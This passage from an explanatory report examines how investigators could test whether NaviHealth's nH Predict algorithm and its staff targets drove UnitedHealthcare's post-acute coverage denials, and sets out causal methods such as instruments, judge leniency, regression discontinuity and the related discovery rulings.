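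The published cases cannot show how often the dates match, which would require a complete or random set of stays. Two other cases resemble Walter's. KFF Health News reported that the insurer of Ken Drost, an 87-year-old recovering from hip surgery, wanted to end his coverage after 16 days, exactly as NaviHealth had predicted. Dolores Millam, who had a broken leg, received her notice in 2020, a couple of days after the predicted date of about August 18. But lawyers and reporters noticed these cases partly because the dates were close. In another case, NaviHealth told the wife of Gary Bent, a brain surgery patient, to expect his discharge on July 4, 2022, then dropped that date and issued its first denial on July 23.

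### Overrides and staff targets

Insurers often cite human review as proof that a score does not decide cases. The override rate, which is the share of cases in which staff depart from the score, can be a misleading test of that claim. Suppose reviewers agree with a score 92% of the time. If the decisions of reviewers who have not seen the score would match it 90% of the time, the score might be changing only two decisions in 100. If they would match it 60% of the time, the score is changing at least 32. An investigator therefore needs both the override rate and decisions from people who did not see the score.

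Recorded overrides may also understate disagreement. At NaviHealth a coordinator could recommend more days and a physician could still refuse them. In 2021 employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that this was happening to patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A file that held only the final decision would not show the coordinator's disagreement. Former case managers also told Ross and Herman that some staff stopped asking for extensions, which left no requests to count.

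The reported staff targets would give people a reason not to ask. Internal documents set a 2022 goal of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and the 2023 goal was less than 1%. NaviHealth calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients combined, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, the manager had to keep their combined stays under 101 days to meet the 2023 target. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. A spokesperson said the company used the 1% target as one of several measures and did not apply it to the care of individual patients.

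Because the target covered a group, it did not require any one patient to leave on the predicted day. A patient who went home five days early could offset one who stayed five days longer. Comparing individual discharge dates with the predictions could therefore show few exact matches even if the target was shortening stays. A better test would use each manager's running total. Managers have more reason to press for a discharge when they are over the target late in a measurement period than when they are under it. If the target influenced decisions, similar patients of the same manager should lose coverage sooner in the months when the manager was over the target. For the comparison to be valid, those months should not coincide with another change, such as a heavier caseload.

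### Rerunning stored cases

The most direct test is to decide the same cases again with the score changed or removed. If the rule runs entirely in software, an investigator can rerun it on the stored inputs and count how many decisions change. This requires the software version that was running at the time and the inputs as they were then.

Where people make the final decision, the investigator has to repeat the human review as well as rerun the rule. Reviewers could receive old files in one of three randomly assigned forms: with the original prediction, with a prediction five days longer, or with none. If the denial rate is the same for all three, the prediction has little influence on reviewers under those conditions. If the rate falls when the prediction is longer, the prediction is changing decisions. The experiment would probably understate the effect at a company with strict targets,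 because a reviewer in a study does not risk a poor evaluation. It would also miss any effect on the timing of reviews unless it includes the coordinators who schedule them.

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, ran a test of this general kind on a different tool. In early 2021 it tried a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes minutes of a company meeting that recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The company attributed the increase to reviewers finding evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The staff noted that clinicians still made the denials and that clinicians using the technology denied requests more often.

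The minutes are good evidence that the model changed decisions, but they do not show whether the additional denials were mistakes. If the company's explanation is right, the original reviewers had been approving care that patients did not qualify for. An independent check of the added denials against Medicare's criteria, like the one the inspector general carried out for its 2022 report, would help settle this.

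### What changed when NaviHealth took over

When an insurer hands its reviews to a new contractor, an investigator can compare decisions before and after. The subcommittee collected UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for post-acute care requests, meaning requests for care in a nursing facility, rehabilitation hospital or long-term hospital after an acute hospital stay. The overall rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, and the rate for nursing facilities alone rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Several things changed over the same years.

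| Year | Post-acute requests denied | Events in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | NaviHealth begins some work for UnitedHealthcare in July |
| 2020 | 10.9% | Medicare relaxes some admission rules for the pandemic in March; Optum buys NaviHealth in May |
| 2021 | 16.3% | UnitedHealthcare tests its automatic authorization model, approves a second tool that points reviewers to evidence, and plans to move post-acute services to NaviHealth |
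| 2022 | 22.7% | NaviHealth's first full year of managing post-acute care, according to the subcommittee; 3% staff target |

Two comparisons suggest that the rise came from something UnitedHealthcare did specifically in post-acute care. The company's denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The post-acute rate at CVS, another of the three largest insurers, stayed fairly stable over the same period, which makes an industry-wide cause such as the pandemic less likely. However, UnitedHealthcare introduced several changes at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. They also cover only requests for admission, not decisions to end a stay.

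The starting date is also in dispute. UnitedHealth Group says that NaviHealth began work for its plans on July 1, 2019, and the court dated the rise in denials from then. If that is right, the 2019 figures already include six months of NaviHealth, and there is no clean year before the change. The steepest increases would also have come well after the tool arrived, which fits the former employees' account that managers later changed how they used it. If the subcommittee's date is right, the increases follow the takeover more closely. Monthly figures from 2017 onward, separated by contractor, would help settle the question.

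The tool's role in admissions is also uncertain. The subcommittee found a January 2022 presentation in which a coordinator used nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" while the patient was in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made authorization decisions. But the company stated in a court filing that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they did so earlier.

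The withdrawal provides a test in the other direction. If nH Predict had been the main cause of refused admissions, refusals should have fallen once coordinators stopped using it. But NaviHealth still refused 14% of requests for nursing facility admission in June 2024, the month that HHS OIG studied. If the company's account is accurate, the tool cannot have directly produced that rate. The rate is no lower than UnitedHealthcare's 12.6% in 2022, though the comparison is rough because NaviHealth's 14% includes other insurers' patients and stricter federal rules took effect in between. The comparison still suggests that the tool was not the main cause of refused admissions. It provides no evidence about decisions to end stays, where coordinators went on using the tool.

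Comparing the length of stays before and after a takeover is also complicated because stays were getting shorter anyway. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* found that between 2015 and 2021 the average nursing facility stay shortened by 6.3 days more in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. Attributing all of a six-day fall to NaviHealth would ignore what other plans were doing at the same time. What happened to NaviHealth patients' health is a separate question that requires outcome data from places that did and did not use NaviHealth.

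### The records an investigator needs

To run these tests, an investigator needs every score the tool produced for each patient, with its date and the software version. The dates matter because NaviHealth ran nH Predict more than once per patient, and a score produced after a decision cannot have caused it. The investigator also needs the threshold or staff target in force, the coordinator's recommendation, the physician's decision and any appeal. Time stamps should record when each person opened the score and the medical file, which could show how long a physician spent on a case. This matters because a NaviHealth supervisor told staff that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing."

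Patients rarely have any of this. Christine Huberty, the Wisconsin lawyer, told Ross and Herman that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint, although NaviHealth said it routinely shared the findings with doctors and patients. Congress can demand more. The subcommittee obtained over 280,000 pages from three insurers, including previously unpublished denial rates by type of facility. Regulators can require data routinely, and HHS OIG has recommended that Medicare collect data on each prior authorization request, including which contractor handled it. That would make it much easier to compare contractors, but without the scores it would not show how staff responded to them.

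Courts can compel an insurer to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit, a process called discovery. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted part of what the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case had asked for:

| Material | Ruling | What it could help to test |
|---|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' judgment | Granted | What the company intended the score to do |
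| The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | Refused | What the tool would predict from altered inputs |
| Nursing facility policies and training from January 2017 | Granted | What changed when the tool arrived |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors from November 2017 | Granted | Whether managers penalized departures from the score |
| Papers of the insurer's AI Review Board about nH Predict | Granted | What the company knew about the tool's effects |
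| Names and contact details of those involved in ending coverage | Granted for 300 patients | How reviewers used the score in actual cases |
| Savings that the company projected from buying NaviHealth, for post-acute care | Granted | Whether it expected shorter stays |
| The companies' overall value, revenue and profits | Refused | Little that bears on individual decisions |

UnitedHealth had argued that nothing before July 2019 was relevant, because its plans did not use nH Predict until then. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed, reasoning that the plaintiffs were entitled to find out how the company's practices changed when it began using the tool. An investigator would want evidence from the earlier period for the same reason.

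Without the source code and data they were refused, the plaintiffs cannot run nH Predict on earlier patients to see how accurate its predictions would have been when they could not influence care. They could still test how the predictions affect reviewers, since that requires only old patient files and the predictions that staff saw. UnitedHealth Group has agreed to provide claims data for the proposed class and has offered a sample of its patient files. But the proposed class includes only people whose benefits the company allegedly denied because of the tool, from November 2019 onward. To find out whether the predictions drove decisions, an expert would also need data on patients whose coverage continued past the predicted date and on patients from before the tool was introduced.

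The company missed the first deadline to hand over the documents. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, from InsuranceNewsNet, reports that the company blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. The company renamed NaviHealth "Home & Community Care" in 2024, according to Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, which matters for anyone searching for later records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14, 2026 to submit expert declarations supporting a class action.

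## Using chance assignment to plans and reviewers

Once an investigator knows that a rule changed decisions, the next step is to find out how those changes affected patients. The best evidence available after the fact comes from settings where patients faced the stricter rule almost at random. Chance sometimes decides which plan a person joins or which reviewer handles their case, and some plans and reviewers deny coverage more often than others.

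### The ratio estimator

Economists call this kind of random assignment an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision. Suppose a government randomly assigns 20,000 people to two plans that differ only in how readily they refuse care.

| | Lenient plan (10,000 people) | Strict plan (10,000 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied care | 1,000 (10%) | 1,800 (18%) | 8 points |
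| Admitted to hospital | 1,200 (12%) | 1,240 (12.4%) | 0.4 points |

The investigator compares everyone in one plan with everyone in the other, including the large majority who never had a denial. Comparing only the denied with the approved would bring confounding back in, because each plan chose whom to deny. If chance made the groups alike at the start, the strict plan's 800 extra denials caused its 40 extra admissions. Dividing one difference by the other gives the ratio estimator:

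0.004 ÷ 0.08 = 0.05

Each denial that the assignment caused added 5 percentage points, on average, to a patient's risk of admission. In symbols, let Z be 1 for people in the strict plan and 0 for the others, D be 1 for anyone denied care, and Y be 1 for anyone admitted to hospital. The estimator is then

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) ÷ (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

where the vertical bar means "among people with".

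The division gives the right answer only if several conditions hold. The assignment must be as good as random, which an investigator can partly check by seeing whether the groups looked alike beforehand. It must also change the number of denials substantially, because dividing by a number near zero gives an unstable result.

The assignment must also affect health only through denials. Data cannot prove this, and a small violation greatly distorts the estimate. Suppose the strict plan also had fewer doctors, and that this alone caused 20 of the 40 extra admissions. A denial would then add only 2.5 points of risk, but the ratio would still be 5, because dividing by 0.08 multiplies any such side effect by 12.5.

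Finally, the strict plan must not approve people whom the lenient plan would have refused. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people whom the lenient plan would have approved, and approves 200 whom the lenient plan would have refused. The strict plan then has 800 more denials. If a refusal raises the risk of admission by 5 percentage points for the 1,000 and 25 points for the 200, the strict plan causes 50 admissions and prevents 50. The ratio of extra admissions to extra denials is zero, even though every refusal does harm.

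The number of people in each plan also matters. With 10,000 in each, a rise in the admission rate from 12% to 12.4% would mean 40 more admissions, a gap that luck could easily produce. An investigator would need about 105,000 in each for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

### Why the estimate covers only marginal patients

In the example, both plans would refuse the same 1,000 of every 10,000 people and approve the same 8,200. The decision depends on the plan only for the remaining 800, the marginal patients. The others therefore add nothing to the difference in admissions, and the 5-point estimate does not apply to them.

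We therefore should not multiply 5 points by all 1,800 of the strict plan's denials and blame the plan for 90 admissions. The 1,000 people whom even the lenient plan refuses may need the care least, so refusing them may do little harm. The 8,200 whom both plans approve may include people for whom a refusal would be disastrous. The estimate is useful to a regulator who wants to know what would happen if the strict plan adopted the lenient plan's standard, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a much harsher rule.

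### A lottery among drug plans

In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) used random assignment to insurance plans to study prior authorization. Medicare covers prescription drugs through private plans and pays nearly all the costs of members with low incomes. If such a member's plan closes, or raises its premium above the subsidy, and the member does not pick another, Medicare assigns one at random from the region's fully subsidized plans. These plans restrict different drugs. In New York in 2009, low-income members had nine to choose from. Six covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required authorization for it.

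Using data from 2007 to 2015, the researchers compared people whose assigned plan restricted a drug with people whose plan covered it without restrictions. They made comparisons only within the same drug, region and year, because insurers tend to restrict expensive and rarely used drugs. About 91% of people stayed in the plan that Medicare assigned them, so adjusting for those who switched raised the raw difference by only about a tenth. The groups were alike in age, sex, race, chronic illness and the previous year's drug use.

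Requiring authorization cut the share of people who used a drug by 26.9%. About half of the lost use shifted to another drug of the same type, and the other half was not replaced. The researchers suggest that many patients learn of the requirement only at the pharmacy and never go back to the doctor to ask for the paperwork or a different prescription. The reductions were larger for older and non-white patients, and somewhat smaller for drug types with high expected benefits.

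A count of denials would miss most of this effect. Of every 100 people who would have taken a drug without the restriction, about 73 still took it and 27 did not. Brot and colleagues assume that insurers reject 4% of requests, which implies about 76 requests and three rejections. The other 24 people who went without the drug were never refused it. Even at a 15% rejection rate, the highest in the range Brot and colleagues took from earlier research, about half of the 27 would never have been refused.

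Across all drugs, the researchers estimate that prior authorization saved $96 per person per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, and cost about $10 in paperwork. They estimated the savings with a model of how patients switch between drugs. The data did not include the prior authorization requests, so they modeled the paperwork cost using costs per request from earlier studies. Savings would exceed paperwork costs even with large errors in these estimates, since the two roughly balance only if each request costs $200 and insurers reject 15% of them. But the $10 excludes patients' time and trouble, and the comparison does not include the cost of any harm to their health.

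The researchers tried to measure that damage. For each person, they calculated the share of the previous year's drugs that the assigned plan restricted, then subtracted the share that person could expect across all the plans in the lottery. They subtracted the expected share because people who take many unusual drugs face more restrictions in any plan and are probably sicker. Going from no restricted drugs to all restricted drugs was associated with a 3.1% lower death rate that year, but the margin of error ran from 20.1% lower to 13.8% higher, which includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm.

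That test was also limited because it counted restrictions only on drugs that people were already taking, while the study found that restrictions mainly discouraged people from starting a drug. The patients whose treatment changed most therefore contributed least to the estimate of harm. The researchers acknowledge that one year may also be too short for a missed drug to affect survival.

The lottery cannot be used to test nH Predict, because the people in the study received their hospital and nursing care through traditional Medicare. The random assignment covered only their drug plans.

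### What happens when a plan closes

*Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans* (Abaluck, Caceres Bravo and colleagues, 2021) studied Medicare Advantage, where members choose their own plans. Among plans in the same county, the share of members who died within a year differed widely. A plan one standard deviation worse than average had a death rate 1.1 percentage points higher, against an overall rate of 4.7%. The researchers adjusted for random variation and for members' age, sex, race and Medicaid eligibility, but some plans might still have attracted sicker people.

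To find out, they used plan closures between 2008 and 2011. Most people stay in the same plan from year to year, even if it has a high death rate. When such a plan closes, its members have to move, and they tend to end up in plans with more typical death rates. If the closed plan had been causing deaths, its former members should start dying at a lower rate than members of similar plans that stayed open. If it had merely attracted sick people, moving them should not change their death rate.

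Their death rate did fall. For each percentage point by which a closed plan's death rate exceeded the norm, its members moved to plans whose rates were 0.72 points lower than those of people who had been in similar plans that stayed open. The members' own death rate came out 0.76 points lower. The ratio is

0.76 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 1.06

with a margin of error from about 0.86 to 1.25. A ratio of zero would have meant that the differences between plans reflected only who joined them. A ratio near one means that, on average, the differences in death rates predict what the plans do to their members' survival.

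This method assumes that plan closures are unrelated to changes in members' health. Many closures followed a 2008 change in federal policy that raised costs for one type of plan, and using only those closures gave a similar ratio of 1.08. Members' age, sex, race and Medicaid eligibility predicted a difference in deaths of only 0.02 points, far too small to explain the result. Even when chance closes a plan, its members choose their next one. If losing a plan made them shop more carefully, they might find better plans than the plans' death rates suggested, and the ratio would be too high. The researchers tested for this using premiums, quality ratings and other plan features, and found a negligible difference.

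The study is strong evidence that the choice of insurer affects survival, but weak evidence about denials, because a plan's closure changes its members' doctors, hospitals, charges and authorization rules all at once. The closures suggested that plans with higher premiums, and plans that paid out a larger share of premiums in claims, reduced members' risk of death. The observed death rates in these plans were, if anything, higher, because sicker people tended to choose them. The estimated effect fits the idea that restricting care increases deaths. But the financial features that the researchers measured explained at most about 3% of the variation between plans, and the researchers suspected that networks of doctors and hospitals accounted for much of the rest. Medicare's star ratings of plan quality did not predict which plans saved lives.

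If an investigator compared closures of plans that used NaviHealth with closures of plans that did not, the ratio would reflect every other difference between the two sets of plans as well as any effect of nH Predict. The method also can't rate individual plans, because a particular plan's death rate can be misleading even when the ratio is one on average. Abaluck and colleagues say in a footnote that the largest insurers, including United, appeared to offer better plans than others. But that finding covers years before United's plans used NaviHealth and rests on unpublished regressions, so it can't show whether the company caused harm.

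In an earlier draft, Abaluck, Caceres Bravo and colleagues (2020) estimated that moving people out of the worst 5% of plans could save tens of thousands of lives a year. That figure is not in the abstract of the published version. Simulations in the published version instead suggest that moving people from a plan at the 75th percentile of death rates to one at the 25th would lower their annual risk of death by 0.6 percentage points. The simulations assume that the better plans could absorb new members without getting worse.

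### Birth months and drug budgets

In *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024) found that a much narrower barrier, a sudden rise in the price patients paid for drugs, increased deaths. Medicare's drug benefit had a spending limit beyond which patients' own costs jumped. The limit did not shrink for people who joined partway through the year, so 65-year-olds with early birthdays had to spread the same amount over more months. For example, with a limit of $2,400, someone who joined in February would have about $218 a month through December, and someone who joined in September would have $600. Two people with identical prescriptions could therefore face "radically different" costs by the end of the year (NBER, *Higher Prescription Drug Cost-Sharing Raises Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries*, 2021).

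People with smaller budgets took fewer drugs and died more often. Each $100 cut in the monthly budget (about 24%) raised the monthly death rate by 0.0164 percentage points, or 13.9%. Among 10,000 people, that is between one and two more deaths a month, on top of about 12.

People born early in the year are also slightly older by December, and birth month might be related to health in other ways. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation 544 times in similar populations to whom the budget rule did not apply. The real estimate was larger than 97.8% of these placebo estimates, about a dozen of which were as large or larger. The effect is probably real, but a result at that percentile leaves its size uncertain.

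When patients cut back on drugs to save money, those at high risk of a heart attack cut back more than those at low risk on the drugs that would have helped them most, such as statins. In a survey of 65-year-olds, only a third thought that stopping their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences. These findings undercut the assumption that patients who need a treatment will get it despite obstacles.

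Prior authorization can be a large obstacle by the same measure. Brot and colleagues estimated that requiring it reduces a drug's use as much as charging the patient $441 per prescription. Still, an investigator should not apply the 13.9% figure to an insurer's authorization rules, because Chandra and colleagues studied people who abruptly stopped taking drugs, some of which can cause dangerous withdrawal. Authorization mostly deters new prescriptions and often leads to a substitute. People who run out of budget may also have less money for food or heating, which an authorization rule would not cause unless they paid for the drug themselves.

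### Strict and lenient judges

Chance can also determine who decides a case. The best-developed studies of this kind concern US disability benefits, where applicants who lose at the early stages can appeal to an administrative law judge. A judge who finishes a case generally receives the oldest one waiting at that hearing office, and applicants cannot choose their judge. Judges have wide latitude, so similar applicants can have very different chances of winning.

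Researchers usually measure a judge's leniency by the share of all other claims that the judge allows, as Autor, Kostol and Mogstad (2020) did for disability appeals in Norway. Leaving out the current case keeps the applicant's own health from affecting the measure. In Norway, a judge's leniency strongly predicted the decision but was unrelated to the characteristics of the case, as expected under random assignment.

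Black, French and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of disability insurance receipt on mortality*, used judges' leniency in this way to study deaths among American applicants. According to an earlier draft (Black, French and colleagues, 2017), they compared people only within the same hearing office and day, because applicants differ between places and over time. They also used the leniency of the judge first assigned to the case, even if another judge decided it, to guard against judges picking cases. The assigned judge decided 96% of cases anyway.

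Among marginal applicants, whom a lenient judge would approve and a strict judge would deny, receiving benefits raised the chance of dying within ten years by 2.8 percentage points. The 2017 draft's explanation is that benefits discourage work, and that losing work harmed these applicants more than the money and health insurance helped them.

Because judges' allowance rates vary widely, the researchers could also look beyond the typical marginal applicant. Moving from a judge who allows 85% of claims to one who allows 90% adds fairly healthy people, while moving from 50% to 55% adds sicker ones. Estimating the effect at each step showed that benefits lowered mortality among people whose claims even fairly strict judges would allow. The 2017 draft points out that most recipients belong to this group, so benefits probably reduce deaths overall. An investigator who saw only the marginal estimate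 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the program as a whole.

Other disability research shows that the estimated effect of benefits depends on which applicants are on the margin. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* uses differences between the examiners who make the first decisions, and estimates that about 23% of applicants were on the margin. Receiving benefits reduced their employment by 28 percentage points on average, with no reduction for the most severely impaired and a 50-point reduction for the least impaired. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024) found an effect on earnings 12% to 15% smaller than *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (French and Song, 2014) found for people who appealed in the 1990s. Hoynes and her colleagues attribute the difference to stricter eligibility rules, which left a sicker group on the margin. An estimate of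 harm per denial can therefore go out of date when an insurer changes its standard, even if a denial would affect each patient the same way as before.

A denial may also be temporary. French and Song report that more than 60% of the people whom a judge denied later received benefits. Their study and those like it therefore compare being allowed benefits now with being denied now and perhaps allowed later. Nursing facility patients can likewise lose coverage and win it back on appeal.

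The effect of disability benefits on survival can also depend on whether people start receiving them or receive larger payments. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a study of people already on disability benefits, in which an extra $1,000 a year cut annual mortality by 0.26 percentage points in the lowest-income group. That finding does not contradict Black and colleagues, because raising an existing recipient's payment affects the incentive to work differently from awarding benefits in the first place.

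### What uniform software takes away

An investigator could use the same design with an insurer's files if requests go to whichever reviewer is free next. The investigator would need each reviewer's approvals as well as denials, since leniency is the share of requests a reviewer approves. The court in the nH Predict case ordered UnitedHealth to name those involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, but files on patients whose coverage ended cannot show how often the same reviewers let it continue. If coordinators cover particular nursing homes, the investigator would have to compare coordinators within the same home, as Black and colleagues made comparisons within the same hearing office. Strict coordinators may also press families harder to leave, which would violate the condition that assignment affects health only through denials.

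The design depends on reviewers disagreeing. If an insurer replaced its reviewers with a single automatic rule, patients with the same inputs would get the same answer as long as the insurer didn't change the software's version or settings, so no patient would face a stricter or more lenient version by chance. Patients would benefit from this consistency, but researchers would lose the comparison that could have shown whether the rule harmed patients.

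Chance assignment between insurers could still help, since the authorization rules that Brot and colleagues studied were also uniform within each plan. But this method requires insurers to use different rules, so there is less to compare as more of them share a tool or a contractor such as NaviHealth.

UnitedHealth says people still make the decisions when staff use nH Predict, so reviewers can differ in how strict they are. Comparing strict and lenient reviewers would estimate the harm from a denial, but not how many denials the score caused. To measure the score's effect, an insurer could hide it from staff in a randomly chosen share of cases. If the software denies coverage to everyone below a fixed score, an investigator can instead compare people just above that score with people just below it.

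## Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below a cut-off. People who score 49.9 and people who score 50.1 are nearly alike, but a decision rule with a cut-off at 50 treats them differently. If hospital admissions jump at exactly 50 and nothing else changes there, the rule probably caused the jump.

### From the score to an estimate of harm

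In this invented example, an insurer's software scores how much further care each nursing facility patient needs, from 0 to 100. It recommends ending coverage for patients who score below 50 and continuing it for everyone else. Reviewers often override its recommendations.

| Score | Insurer ends coverage | Patient returns to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 70% | 15.5% |
| 40 to 50 | 70% | 17.5% |
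| 50 to 60 | 20% | 17.0% |
| 60 to 70 | 20% | 19.0% |

If the four groups are the same size, 16.5% of patients below the cut-off return to hospital, compared with 18.0% of those above it. Ending coverage looks protective because patients with high scores are sicker and return more often whatever the insurer decides.

To remove that difference, the investigator estimates the risk at the cut-off itself. On each side, the risk rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points of score. Extending the lower line from the middle of its groups up to 50 gives a risk of 18.5%. Extending the upper line down to 50 gives 16.0%. The jump in returns to hospital is the difference, 2.5 points, and the jump in coverage endings is 70% minus 20%, or 50 points. Because reviewers override the software, the investigator divides the first jump by the second, using the same ratio estimator as in the lottery among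 plans:

0.025 ÷ 0.50 = 0.05

Ending coverage raised the risk of return by 5 percentage points for the marginal patients at the cut-off. The formula is the same as for the two plans, with Z equal to 1 for people just below the cut-off and 0 for people just above it. If reviewers always followed the software, the divisor would be 1 and the effect would equal the jump in returns.

The design uses only people near the cut-off, so it needs a lot of data. A simple comparison of two groups with risks of 18.5% and 16.0% would need about 3,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating the slope on each side of the cut-off as well raises that to roughly 14,000 people per side.

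As with the two plans, the rule must also affect health only through the insurer's decision. That would not be true if a nurse called every patient who scored below 50.

### Checking for a pile-up

Facility staff who know about the cut-off have a reason to raise patients' scores above it. They might record a patient's walking as slightly worse than it is, turning a score of 49 into 51. A chart of the scores would then show too few patients just below 50 and too many just above. The patients whose scores staff raised may have had more attentive nurses or more persistent families, so patients on the two sides would no longer be comparable. Researchers usually treat a sudden change in the number of cases at the cut-off as a sign that the design has failed, according to *Flexible Covariate Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021).

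*The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) applies this test to elections, with a party's margin of victory as the score. The p-value is 0.94, so if parties could not precisely control their margins, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 94% of the time. The result is less reassuring in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023), which uses data on students. Among the students with scores closest to the cut-off, 208 were on one side and 67 on the other, and the p-value was below 0.10.

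### Checking earlier characteristics and the window

The investigator should then repeat the calculation on facts that were settled before the software produced the score, such as age and the previous year's hospital stays. The rule cannot have changed these, so a jump in them means the groups already differed. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends testing every characteristic that would probably differ if people had manipulated the score. In the student data, students on the two sides differed by only 0.08 course credits, against an average of 4.43. This is somewhat reassuring, despite the uneven numbers of students on each side.

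An investigator who tests 40 characteristics should expect about two to show a statistically significant jump by chance alone. Finding no jumps also doesn't rule out differences in characteristics that the files may omit, such as whether a patient has a daughter nearby who can help her at home.

The remaining check is whether the estimate changes with the window, the range of scores included. A narrow window includes few people, which makes the estimate noisy, but widening it makes the estimate depend more on the assumption that risk follows a straight line. In the invented example, comparing simple averages gives a jump of 0.5 points within 10 points of the cut-off and 2.3 within one point. Fitting lines gives 2.5 at any width, but only because the example's risks follow straight lines. Real risks may curve, so an estimate that changes a lot with the window deserves little trust.

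*Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference* (2024) lists all three checks as standard practice. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for judging studies, also covers how researchers chose the window. Using a published formula makes it harder for them to pick a width that gives the answer they want.

### Why automated rules suit this design

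Human reviewers rarely have an exact cut-off, and they may respond to things that aren't recorded. Software applies the same cut-off to everyone, and an insurer can log the score, cut-off and software version for each decision. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into automatic approval and human review. If the model used a score with a cut-off, requests just above and just below it would be nearly alike, and comparing them would show whether human review led to more denials and worse outcomes for patients.

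Many rules combine a large number of inputs, and the line between approval and refusal can then be too complicated to draw. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, developed a method for such rules. It estimates how likely each person would have been to get approval if their inputs had been slightly different:

1. Put all the inputs on a common scale, and choose a small distance.
2. For each person, generate several hundred imaginary people whose inputs lie within that distance of the real ones.
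3. Run the rule on all of them and record the share it approves.
4. Drop everyone whose share is 0% or 100%.
5. Among the rest, compare people whom the rule approved with people whom it refused, adjusting for the share.

For example, suppose software approves a longer stay if a patient is over 75 and scores below 40 on a mobility test.

| Patient | Share of slightly altered versions that the rule approves | Used in the comparison? |
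|---|---|---|
| Age 85, mobility 20 | 100% | No |
| Age 85, mobility 40 | About 50% | Yes |
| Age 75, mobility 40 | About 25% | Yes |
| Age 60, mobility 20 | 0% | No |

The adjustment in the last step matters because the patients at 25% are ten years younger than those at 50% and probably differ in other ways. Among patients with the same share, which side of the line someone falls on is close to random. When staff can override the rule, Narita and Yata use its recommendation as an instrument and again divide one difference by the other.

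The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 10,000 people and 100 inputs, where it was much less biased than a plain comparison of treated and untreated people. They also applied it to $10 billion of US COVID-19 relief, which the government gave to hospitals that met its eligibility criteria. Qualifying raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. A plain comparison suggested that every extra $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When the researchers compared hospitals with similar chances of qualifying, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and the researchers concluded that the money had little or no effect.

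### When the design fails

The method requires running the rule on altered inputs, which the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case cannot do without the source code and data. However, Narita and Yata's calculation uses only the rule's outputs, so an insurer or a neutral expert could run the altered cases without handing over the code. If the rule uses a single score, an investigator who has the scores and decisions can also look for the score at which denials rise sharply, although frequent overrides make it harder to find.

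nH Predict poses a further problem. It forecasts a length of stay, so there may be no cut-off to find. Many of its inputs also move in steps, so a patient's answers may have no slightly different version to test.

The comparison also goes wrong when the cut-off changes without the investigator's knowledge. Suppose the insurer in the first example raised its cut-off from 50 to 55 halfway through the year. The jumps at 50 would shrink by about half, and the jump at 55 would distort the fitted line. A dated log of cut-off changes solves this, because the investigator can then measure each score from the cut-off in force on the day of the decision.

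If staff code patients so that their scores cross the cut-off, an investigator may still be able to estimate a range for the effect. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) describes a method, but it works only if researchers can use the observed scores to reconstruct what the scores would have been without manipulation.

Even a perfect design measures the effect only for people near the cut-off. The 5-point estimate in the first example could be very wrong for a patient who scored 10, or for one who scored 90 and lost coverage because a reviewer overrode the software.

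### The copayment on day 21

Several studies of care during and after a hospital stay use cut-offs in Medicare's payment rules. One is day 21 in a nursing facility, when most traditional Medicare patients go from paying nothing to owing over $150 a day. Werner and colleagues studied nearly 5.6 million admissions between 2012 and 2016 and found that more patients left on day 20 (3.7% of the total) than on any other day.

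Comparing patients who left before day 21 with those who stayed would be unfair, since sicker people tend to stay longer. The study instead used the fact that the 20 free days can cover more than one stay. A patient who returns after using 12 of them has eight left, while one who has used four has 16. The number of days already used serves as an instrument, so the design is not a strict regression discontinuity. Among 291,134 such admissions, each day already used was associated with a stay about 0.3 days shorter.

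Each day cut from a stay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point rise in the share of patients who returned to hospital within 30 days of leaving it, from an average of 29.3%. Medicare paid $396 less per patient over the first 90 days, even though it paid $179 more for care after the facility stay.

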